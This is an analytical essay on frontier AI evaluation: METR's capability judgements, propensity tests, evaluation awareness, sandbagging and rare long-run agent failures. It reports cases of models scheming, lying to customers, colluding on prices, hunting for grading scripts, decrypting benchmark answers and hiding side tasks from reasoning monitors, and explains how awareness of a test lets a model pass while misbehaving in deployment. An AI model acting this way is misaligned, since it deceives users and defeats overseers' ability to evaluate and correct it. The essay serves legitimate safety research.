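The 2025 argument depended on projecting from a measured horizon. By mid-2026, METR could not measure that horizon reliably for the strongest models and increasingly relied on other evidence.

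| Model | METR's main evidence | What METR asked or concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 38 hard software tasks, one open-ended research task, past trends and a little information from Anthropic | "Likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, all from Anthropic, with three METR tests as a supplement | The same judgement, though the model would probably speed researchers up noticeably |
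| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | Five tasks over ten business days | Would the model dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and had AI already done so while Anthropic was developing it? |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (tested by September, published in November) | Strong performance on one AI research task, the questionnaire and an interview | "Uncertain", but full automation of AI research is unlikely |

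METR chose the Mythos 5 tasks to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but the tasks did not establish one. METR based its view that the model could not automate long projects on the mistakes the model made. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on the open-ended task it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. METR also thought the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend improvement. Without an upper limit, they would also be consistent with a larger improvement, and METR said that a more confident assessment would require more time, tests and information.

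In 2025, METR made its own measurement, and OpenAI's statements supported it. For Mythos 5.1, the main evidence was information from Anthropic. METR also says in the Anthropic system card that a source it could not disclose gave it more confidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. The Mythos 5 tests had not provided an upper limit, so this source is an important part of the case that readers cannot examine.

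METR's own three tests still provided some evidence. Mythos 5.1 did very well on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a coding task where it could measure its progress continuously. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the model specifically for such tasks. The model performed below expert level on a set of conceptual arguments and on Sunlight, which requires open-ended research and a written report. The Anthropic researcher METR interviewed had noticed a similar weakness.

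METR used this evidence to make a different argument from the one it had made for OpenAI in 2025, which was that models were too unreliable on long tasks. Mythos 5.1 was strong wherever it received frequent, objective feedback, but METR expected much of AI research to depend on foresight and on working out how to tell whether an idea is good. METR had only two tests of such judgement for Mythos 5.1, and the argument would weaken quickly if a new model did well on both.

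Anthropic had also come to rely less on tests. It considers its threshold for automated AI research met if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress, which it judges by whether the pace doubles and stays there. Recent models had beaten the highest human scores on many of its automated research tests, so it did not run them on Mythos 5.1. The most important factor in its judgement was its staff's experience of working with the model. Anthropic did run CoBench, which gives a model old internal code, logs and messages and asks it to find the causes of problems that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

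Staff experience is valuable evidence because no outside test reproduces months of real research, but it is easy to collect badly. In February, Anthropic argued, based partly on an internal survey, that Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of entry-level researchers. METR reviewed the case and found it inadequate. It also expected Anthropic to make clear that one respondent had never directly answered whether the model could soon do such a job. Such checks are useful but require access to the respondents or their raw answers, not just a company summary.

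The move towards company information was uneven. For Opus 5.5, METR again said it based its assessment mainly on the model's abilities in difficult, long tasks. It also asked whether AI had already sped up research during the model's development, a question about the company that testing the model alone cannot answer. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) had already announced a plan to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time.

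The conclusions narrowed as the evidence changed. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report judged takeover risk for the next six months, while the later summaries judged what a particular model could do for AI research. None of the published conclusions about these four Anthropic models addressed rogue replication. They also included no forecast, which matters because a judgement about Mythos 5 in June is weak evidence about the stronger models Anthropic might already have been using internally.

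The judgement on Mythos 5.2 was the most cautious. METR recorded its observations on 23 September, after testing a snapshot that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early", and published them nearly seven weeks later, on 9 November. By then it had completed a separate study inside Anthropic with access to much more internal information, and it referred readers to that study for its broader view of how far AI was automating the company's research.

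## Testing for deception and sabotage when models recognise tests

METR's argument for low risk depended mainly on what models could not do. As the limits of what models can do become harder to find, evaluators need better evidence of what models choose to do, which they get from propensity tests. But a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

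### How a propensity test works

Evaluators choose a kind of misconduct, such as sabotage, and write a scenario in which it would serve some goal. For example, an agent might be told to finish a job quickly and find that a monitoring program is slowing it down. It can switch the monitor off, or it can report the problem and finish late. Evaluators run the scenario many times because a model's choices vary. They then count the cases of misconduct, reading the actions and the chain of thought to help tell deliberate acts from mistakes.

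The measured rate of scheming depends heavily on how strongly the test scenario prompts the model to pursue a goal. In 2025 Apollo Research compared an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 with the released version. With no goal and no nudge, the released model schemed half as often as the checkpoint. With a strong instruction to pursue a goal, the two versions' rates did not differ significantly. Apollo also acknowledged that its tests do not separate a model's ability to scheme from its tendency to do so, so a low rate may mean that a model is well behaved or that it is bad at scheming.

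A test's instructions can elicit misconduct even when the test is meant to measure something else. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, Claude Opus 4.6 was told that only its bank balance after a year would count. Anthropic reports in its system card that the model colluded on prices and lied to customers about refunds. While deciding whether to pay back $3.50, it reasoned that "every dollar counts". Anthropic was not certain how much the prompt contributed, so this is better evidence of how the model behaves under single-minded instructions than of how it usually behaves.

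The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. In its simulated AI lab, it again found no sabotage of safety research. It also measured how often the model refused the work and how well it recognised the simulation:

| What the institute measured | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused safety research tasks | 62% | 60% | 26% |
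| Mentioned, without being asked, that it might be in a test | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| When asked, identified a single simulated interaction as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| When shown a simulated and a real conversation, picked out the simulated one | 62% | 72% | 80% |

Opus 4.6 refused much less often than the older models, so it had more chances to sabotage the research, and the absence of sabotage is stronger evidence in its case than in theirs. But it was the best of the three at recognising the simulation, although it mentioned tests least often. The institute warned that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it.

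### What good conduct in a test is worth

Good conduct in a test is evidence about deployment only so far as the model cannot tell the two apart, or does not act on the difference. A simple equation makes this exact:

d − t = (q − f) × (u − r)

- t is the rate of misconduct in the test.
- d is the rate in deployment.
- q is the share of test runs that the model takes for tests.
- f is the share of real situations that it mistakes for tests.
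- u is its rate of misconduct when it believes the situation is real.
- r is its rate when it believes it is in a test.

The test rate t is a weighted average, q × r + (1 − q) × u, and so is the deployment rate d, which is f × r + (1 − f) × u. Subtracting one from the other gives the equation. The equation assumes that the test otherwise resembles deployment and that the model either believes it is in a test or does not, although real models may be unsure.

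Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests, mistakes 20% of real situations for tests, never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and otherwise misbehaves 5% of the time. It would misbehave in 1% of test runs and 4% of real situations. If it recognised every test, it would never misbehave in one, however badly it behaved in real situations. Apollo Research's *Science of scheming* likewise says that a sufficiently capable schemer would pass evaluations while covertly pursuing its own goals.

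The gap is zero if either bracket is zero. A model that recognises every test but always behaves the same way is as easy to evaluate as one that never notices. The gap can also be negative, because a model may behave worse when it suspects a test, perhaps because nothing seems to be at stake. The test will then exaggerate the danger.

### How often models recognise tests

The simplest measure of test recognition is how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test. Hobbhahn (2025), who heads Apollo, put this rate at about 1% or 2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. In an experimental model that Apollo studied with OpenAI, the rate rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a later one. The later checkpoint regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it.

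These rates vary so much between tests that a single figure for a model means little. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate Apollo report in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of runs in scheming tests. Li and colleagues also treat such mentions as a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, since a model may recognise one without writing that down.

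Li and colleagues estimated an upper bound by asking 12 models directly which transcripts came from tests and which from real use. There were 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.89, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.83. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest, at 0.76. The newest model in each closed-source family did best.

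A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the true rate probably lies between the two kinds of measurement. That range is wide for Opus 4.6. The upper bound also depends on the model answering honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test.

Researchers can narrow the range by looking inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on models' internal activations could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases for Claude Mythos Preview, though the model mentioned a test in only 0.8%.

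Newer Claude models show more evaluation awareness on a stricter measure, in which an AI investigator reads a model's internal states and a judge scores whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports from Anthropic's system card that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 met that standard, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. This is a good objection, because nobody can correct the test results for awareness without that information.

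### Whether recognition changes what models do

The clearest evidence that recognising a test reduces misconduct comes from an experiment by Apollo and OpenAI on o3. Researchers took transcripts in which the model had reasoned about being in a test, removed that reasoning, and let the model continue. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they added such reasoning to transcripts that lacked it, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Suppose those differences approximate u − r, the drop in the misconduct rate when o3 believes it is being tested. If o3 also recognised tests 50 percentage points more often than it mistook real work for tests, its misconduct rate would be about 3 to 5.5 percentage points higher in deployment than in the tests.

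Anthropic tried to suppress Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested. It recorded the model's activations on pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other not, and subtracted one set from the other. This gives a vector, a direction in the model's activations, which researchers can weaken while the model runs, a technique called steering. Steering with one of the four vectors Anthropic tried moderately increased misaligned behaviour in its automated audits. The largest increases were in cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up.

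In tests where Opus 4.6 could sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or blackmail someone, steering left misconduct close to zero, which is somewhat reassuring. But when Anthropic checked the blackmail test, it found that steering had reduced the model's unspoken awareness of being tested but left a good deal of it. Anthropic also suggests that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse. If so, suppressing awareness would make the model look worse than it is in real use.

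Telling a model that its task is a test has mixed effects. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It used a single environment and a line chosen because it had been the most revealing in earlier work.

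OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models studied made acceptable decisions less often in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's correct objective improved its results substantially, while telling it a wrong one made them substantially worse. The gap was largest for models that most often guessed the objective wrongly. For instance, a model that thinks the test measures persistence might push past a restriction that it would respect in real use.

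This may also explain peralice's result, since the model was told in the added line that the benchmark measured its behaviour. A model's behaviour may depend more on the purpose it attributes to a test than on whether it recognises the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two further results that fit this view. In one study, reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. Another found that the ability to recognise a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition.

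Evaluators have to measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, for each model and each test, which takes time. They cannot assume that awareness always hides misconduct, or correct for it with a standard adjustment.

### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo had at most 12 days to test Opus 4.6 before its release. It received one early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its testing window was shorter than those dates suggest.

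Later accounts, including *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, say that Apollo declined to give an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the tests. The statement Apollo co-wrote for the system card gives a fuller explanation. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment but saw high levels of reasoning about evaluation. It concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment and said its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

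The existing tests were uninformative because the model recognised them, and Apollo lacked the time to build better ones. More time might have produced a result, although nobody knows whether the new experiments would have worked. Apollo was right to withhold a judgement, because many readers would have taken a count of zero as evidence that the model was safe.

In the UK institute's simulation, the same model mentioned tests in only 2.3% of interactions. The institute used an early snapshot and the two groups' scenarios differed, so the results do not conflict. Counting only mentions would have missed how well Opus 4.6 could recognise the simulation. The report is useful because the institute also asked the model directly and published the answers beside the finding of no sabotage.

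Evaluation awareness was also a problem for Anthropic's own case for releasing Opus 4.6. In a separate report on sabotage risk, the company claimed that its assessment had found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. METR (2026) reviewed that report, and according to the forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR's primary concern about the alignment assessment was evaluation awareness. Evidence of good conduct alone cannot show that the model lacks the ability to hide its goals.

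### Sandbagging and the written reasoning

Test awareness can distort capability results too. A model might deliberately underperform (sandbagging) to avoid the extra safeguards that a high score would bring. It might also use its knowledge of the test to score higher. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-research benchmark and decrypted its answers.

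Anthropic checked Opus 4.6 for sandbagging in three ways:

- **Reading transcripts.** Another Claude model graded 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, and researchers reviewed the ones it flagged. They found no explicit sandbagging.
- **Comparing snapshots.** Anthropic looked for tasks where a later snapshot did clearly worse than an earlier one, which could mean that the model had begun to hide an ability. It found eight among about 200. Six had ordinary explanations, such as refusals. The other two concerned weapons-related abilities, and Anthropic did not fully understand the decline but thought it was probably harmless.
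- **Suppressing awareness.** Steering did not significantly change the model's scores on two sets of questions about laboratory biology.

Together, these checks make crude sandbagging unlikely. But comparing snapshots would miss a model that had underperformed throughout training, and Anthropic says subtle sandbagging that the model never mentions "could easily go undetected".

*Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning. Opus 4.6's reasoning already revealed less than Opus 4.5's in one of Anthropic's tests, where a model had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that could read its reasoning. Opus 4.5 referred to the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected in 18% of attempts,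 more than earlier models had managed in that setting.

By December 2026, visible reasoning had become weaker evidence more generally. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In propensity tests, a falling count of suspicious thoughts in the visible reasoning is therefore no longer good evidence that a model has fewer of them.

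### Proposed remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to make scenarios more realistic. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026) placed Gemini models in Google's own alignment research codebases and gave them chances to misbehave. The models did not scheme unprompted, and they rarely showed awareness of a test. They sometimes schemed when prompts gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to act with more agency. But prompts that encouraged agency were also the usual cause of test awareness, so prompts that elicit scheming can also lead models to recognise the test.

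Outside evaluators rarely get to work in a company's real codebase. Realism is also hard to judge, because a scenario has to match what the model believes about the world. Hobbhahn recalls that OpenAI's o4-mini would not accept that a successor called o4 or o5 existed, so Apollo had to rewrite a scenario until the model found it plausible. Models are also often wrong about the date, and the correct date can make them suspicious. Apollo now needs much longer to build good tests.

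Evaluators can also build tests from real usage. In one method proposed at OpenAI, they take a real conversation, delete the last answer and have the new model write a replacement. Li and colleagues found traces of the model that originally wrote the answers in such conversations, even after replacing the last nine messages. Before release, there are few or no real conversations with the new model to use instead. Agents are harder to test this way, because once the new model takes a different action from the old one, the evaluator has to simulate everything that follows.

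A developer can compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves in production, as OpenAI has started to do. This is probably the best check on whether a test predicts real behaviour, but outside evaluators can do it only if the company shares its data, and nobody can do it for a new model until people are using it.

Apollo argues that outside evaluators should get access to a model's internal activations, and to a steerable version of the model whenever the developer has used one in its own tests, so that they can repeat experiments like Anthropic's. The request is reasonable because evaluators otherwise have to test the model under conditions that the developer itself considers inadequate.

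Methods that use a model's internals also have errors. Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 about as strongly as it could without degrading the output, and some awareness of being tested remained. To look for unspoken awareness in the blackmail test, Anthropic used a model trained to describe activations in words. It sampled 50 points in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any one description suggested a test. If each point had a 2% chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, this rule would flag 64% of transcripts from a model with no awareness. The fall in measured awareness under steering is therefore more informative than the absolute level.

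Access to intermediate checkpoints could show how misconduct and awareness of being tested develop during training. Apollo Research proposes third-party "training-run assessments", in which evaluators would examine checkpoints, samples of the model's behaviour during training, and the rewards it received. If misconduct fell just as awareness rose, evaluators would have reason to suspect that the model had learned to hide it. They would still have to rule out that training had made the model better behaved. Apollo has an interest in the proposal because it intends to sell or otherwise provide such expertise, but tests of the final checkpoint alone cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

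Developers could instead make recognition harmless by training models to behave the same way whether or not they suspect a test, which is what Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks for. Training models not to recognise tests looks riskier. In Apollo's work with OpenAI, researchers removed examples that mentioned evaluation from a small training run, and the model's awareness of being tested rose anyway. Hobbhahn worries that every fix might make this awareness less visible without reducing it.

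### Why the length of a run matters

A long deployment gives a model more chances to detect that it is not being tested. Over two weeks, customers reply in their own time, payments clear, colleagues change their minds and outside websites report current news. An hour-long scenario contains little of this. A model might treat the short scenario as a possible test and behave cautiously, but become confident during a long deployment that it is not being tested.

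This is an argument, not an experimental finding, but small clues could add up quickly. Suppose a model starts with even odds that its situation is real, and each hour brings one independent clue that is 10% more likely in real life than in a test. After 50 hours, the odds that the situation is real would be about 117 to 1. A longer simulation would not necessarily help, because each extra hour is another chance for a mistake in it. Longer runs would raise q and lower f in the equation, so any effect of awareness on conduct would have more influence on the gap.

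Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models' best AUROC for recognising tests was 0.83 on all transcripts and 0.95 on agent transcripts. This may be because agent transcripts usually contain more material, but they also differ from chats in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. An agent may also lose earlier clues when its scaffold condenses the record, and an agent that starts afresh every hour can rely only on its notes.

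Even if models get better at recognising tests as a task goes on, they won't necessarily behave worse. The agents in Hsu and Arnesen's long tasks behaved better in real use than in evaluations. Evaluators could test whether recognition improves by saving a long simulation and a long real deployment at regular intervals, then asking a separate copy of the model at each saved point whether the situation is real. If its answers became more accurate over time, results from short scenarios would deserve less weight for agents that run for weeks.

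## What a clean test record implies about rare and delayed failures

Even a model that behaves the same way in tests and in real use may fail too rarely, or too late in a run, for a short test to reveal the failure. The highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean record is easy to calculate, and for agents that run for weeks it is much higher than most people would guess.

### The rule of three

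Suppose an agent fails in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent of one another. The chance that n runs all go well is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest plausible failure rate after a clean record, statisticians ask which value of p would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound is:

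p ≈ 3 / n

If an agent completes n independent runs without a failure, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate at about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure. After 300 clean runs, an agent could still have a failure rate of 1%, which would produce about 10,000 failures in a million deployment runs.

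The bound is pessimistic by design, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. For example, if 300 runs contain none of five kinds of misconduct, adding a 1% bound for each kind gives 5%, but the same record bounds the chance that a run contains any of them at 1%.

A clean record is good evidence against common failures but poor evidence against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how well a clean record can distinguish a given harm rate from half that rate. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. For harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result on 100,000 prompts would not double the odds in favour of the lower rate.

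These figures all assume independent runs, but repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of sets of repeated attempts had the same result every time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. If 300 clean runs consist of six attempts at each of 50 tasks, they may provide little more evidence than 50 independent runs, which would raise the bound to about 6%. The test runs must also resemble the runs in deployment, which they do not if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

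### From runs to hours

The same reasoning applies to hours of testing if the agent's hourly failure rate, λ, is constant. The chance of no failure in T hours is then e^(−λT), so a clean record gives an approximate 95% upper confidence bound on λ of 3/T.

If each of the 300 clean runs lasted two hours, the evaluator has 600 hours of testing and a bound of 0.005 failures an hour. A two-week run lasts 336 hours, so the highest plausible chance that it fails is:

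1 − e^(−0.005 × 336) = 0.81

The record that limits failures in two-hour runs to 1% is therefore compatible with failure in 81% of two-week runs.

A Bayesian calculation gives a figure closer to a best guess. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate should, after t₀ clean hours, put the chance of surviving another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 600 clean hours, the chance of surviving another two weeks is 64%, so the chance of failure is 36%. An observer with good reasons to expect a very reliable system could justify a lower chance of failure, but most of that confidence would come from those reasons rather than from the test.

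### When the failure rate changes during a run

Assuming a constant rate is fairly generous to the test. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper, point out that a system whose failure rate changes during a mission needs even more testing, because testers have to measure the rate separately at each stage. The table shows what 300 clean two-hour runs would imply under four patterns. (Statisticians call the failure rate at a given moment, among runs that have not yet failed, the hazard.)

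| Hazard during the run | How it might arise | Highest plausible chance that a two-week run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Falling: halves whenever the elapsed time quadruples | Most failures come from misreading the instructions at the start | 12% |
| Constant | A tool error is as likely in one hour as in the next | 81% |
| Rising: doubles whenever the elapsed time doubles | Mistakes accumulate in the agent's notes | Almost 100% |
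| Delayed: zero for the first ten hours | The agent's login expires and it borrows someone else's | 100% |

The 600 hours of testing provide no evidence about delayed failures, because they consist of the first two hours repeated 300 times. Another 3,000 two-hour runs would not help. Even a slowly rising hazard can cause problems. If the hazard grew by only 15% each time the elapsed time doubled, the figure in the last column would be 99%.

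Nobody has good evidence about how agents' failure rates change over weeks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord explored the possibility that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. METR's 50% time horizon would then be a half-life. Later analyses seemed to show that this chance, called the hazard, falls as a task goes on. Zhao proves that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard appear to fall. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 50% chance of failure in every hour and the other half carry a 1% chance. The overall hourly failure rate would appear to fall from about 25% in the first hour to about 1% in the eleventh, even though the rate within each task stays constant.

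Zhao also tested whether a short task matches the beginning of a longer one. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered average accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in the short and long versions. Longer lists in the prompt seem to explain much of the drop. The task was artificial, but the result means that a clean record on a two-hour task may not show how a model would perform in even the first two hours of a two-week job.

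*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the hazard accelerates as agents take more steps, but its projections are hard to follow. It gives a success rate of 42% over eight steps, based on an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61 to the eighth power is only about 2%. Averaging over very different cases might explain the discrepancy.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which failures tended to begin early and show symptoms late. A short test may end before the symptoms appear, although a careful reader of the transcript might still find the original mistake.

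The same paper contains a simple model of how this could happen. At each step, the agent has a 3% chance of introducing an error. While its work contains an error, it has a 5% chance of failing at each step. If the agent never corrects its errors, and an error can cause failure only from the next step onwards, about 5% of ten-step runs fail. An evaluator who assumed a constant hazard would predict failure in 43% of 100-step runs, but the model gives 89%. In practice agents correct some of their errors, which lowers the long-run failure rate, so evaluators would learn a good deal by measuring how often an agent does this.

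### How much testing a two-week bound requires

Unless evaluators make assumptions about the hazard, they have to run the agent for the full two weeks. They need 299 clean runs, or about 100,000 agent-hours, to bound the failure rate at 1%, and 473 runs if one fails. Assuming a constant hazard leaves the total hours about the same but lets them use 50,000 two-hour runs.

Agents are easier to copy than aircraft computers. Butler and Finelli thought that testers of fault-tolerant systems could rarely afford to test more than ten at once, but an evaluator with enough compute could start all 299 agents at the same time. The agents would still need two weeks to finish, which would take up the whole of a ten-business-day window like the one METR had with Claude Opus 5.5.

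A possible shortcut is to start the agent partway through, with the files and notes it might have on day nine. Evaluators already do something similar for dangerous tasks with several milestones. They set up the situation an agent would face before each milestone and give it a few attempts from there. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what can be concluded if every attempt fails, which is the reassuring result when the task is dangerous.

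How much a clean test record implies depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure in deployment sends it back to the beginning, the record shows, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the guarantee covers only ten attempts. An always-on agent with its own files will often keep its progress, so the weaker guarantee probably applies.

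The calculation also assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed from the situations it reaches in deployment than from the prepared ones. The test does not check this, which is a serious weakness for long runs. A prepared version of day nine may lack the accumulated mistakes that would cause a failure, and producing a real one takes nine days. Evaluators could use files and notes from an older model's deployment, but these would contain that model's mistakes rather than the new model's.

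### Forecasting from the highest measured probabilities

The best reply to the rule of three is that counting failures wastes information. A prompt that produced a harmless answer may have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful one, and evaluators can measure that chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such measurements to predict failures that never appeared in testing. Their method has four steps:

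1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They call this the elicitation probability.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier prompts.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the riskiest of n prompts in deployment.

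The straight line means that −ln p for the riskiest prompt shrinks by the same proportion whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. −ln p has then fallen by one third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Another fall of one third gives 6.1, or a 0.2% chance, for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts, and one more gives 4.1, or 1.7%, for the riskiest of 100,000. An evaluator who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

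Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. A forecast with a tenfold margin of error is imprecise, but it is still more useful than a count of zero failures.

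Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate from log-probabilities. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled many full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer would exceed 50%. They also forecast power-seeking and similar choices fairly accurately, but only on multiple-choice questions.

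The method assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and differ only in number. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when this is false, though they acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new applications for it. Even small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked the open-weight model Phi-4 how best to spread xenophobic attitudes and estimated the chance of a harmful answer at less than one in a million, but one rewording of the question raised it to 19%.

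Later work has mainly made the probabilities easier to measure. Angell and colleagues sample from a version of the model steered towards harmful answers, then correct for how much more likely the steering made each answer. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but the method requires access to the weights, and they tried it only on single answers from models that do not reason before answering. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs only a model's outputs, but its estimates varied substantially with the choice of prompts.

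Deployment simulation, OpenAI's name for replacing the last answer in real conversations, addresses the choice of prompts more directly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared the method's forecasts for three GPT-5-series models with the rates of misbehaviour after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of those rates.

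The largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts was for how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast, apparently because the simulation did not reproduce the production system closely enough. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model, although they did better for behaviours whose rates had changed substantially. Simulation is also likely to miss very rare failures, since one that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones.

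Forecasting can partly make up for having too few tests, but it helps much less when the tests are too short. Jones and colleagues could measure a probability for each prompt because a single answer takes little time to generate, but 100 attempts at each of 100 two-week tasks would take 3.4 million agent-hours.

Other methods split a rare event into stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion this way. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal representations to identify unfinished answers that look likelier to end in the rare event, and repeatedly shifts its samples towards them. Evaluators could try something similar with long-running agents by saving each agent's state every day and making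 more copies of those that seem closest to failing. If they could find a reliable sign of approaching failure, this might greatly reduce the number of runs needed, but observing a failure on day nine would still take nine days.

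## How agents' behaviour changes over long deployments

A long run gives an agent more chances to fail, even if its behaviour stays the same. Its behaviour may also change, because after three weeks, for example, it has a longer history, it and others have altered its surroundings, and it may be running on a newer model. Evaluators can build some of these conditions into a short test, so it helps to know which ones affect behaviour most.

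### Early experiments and newer models

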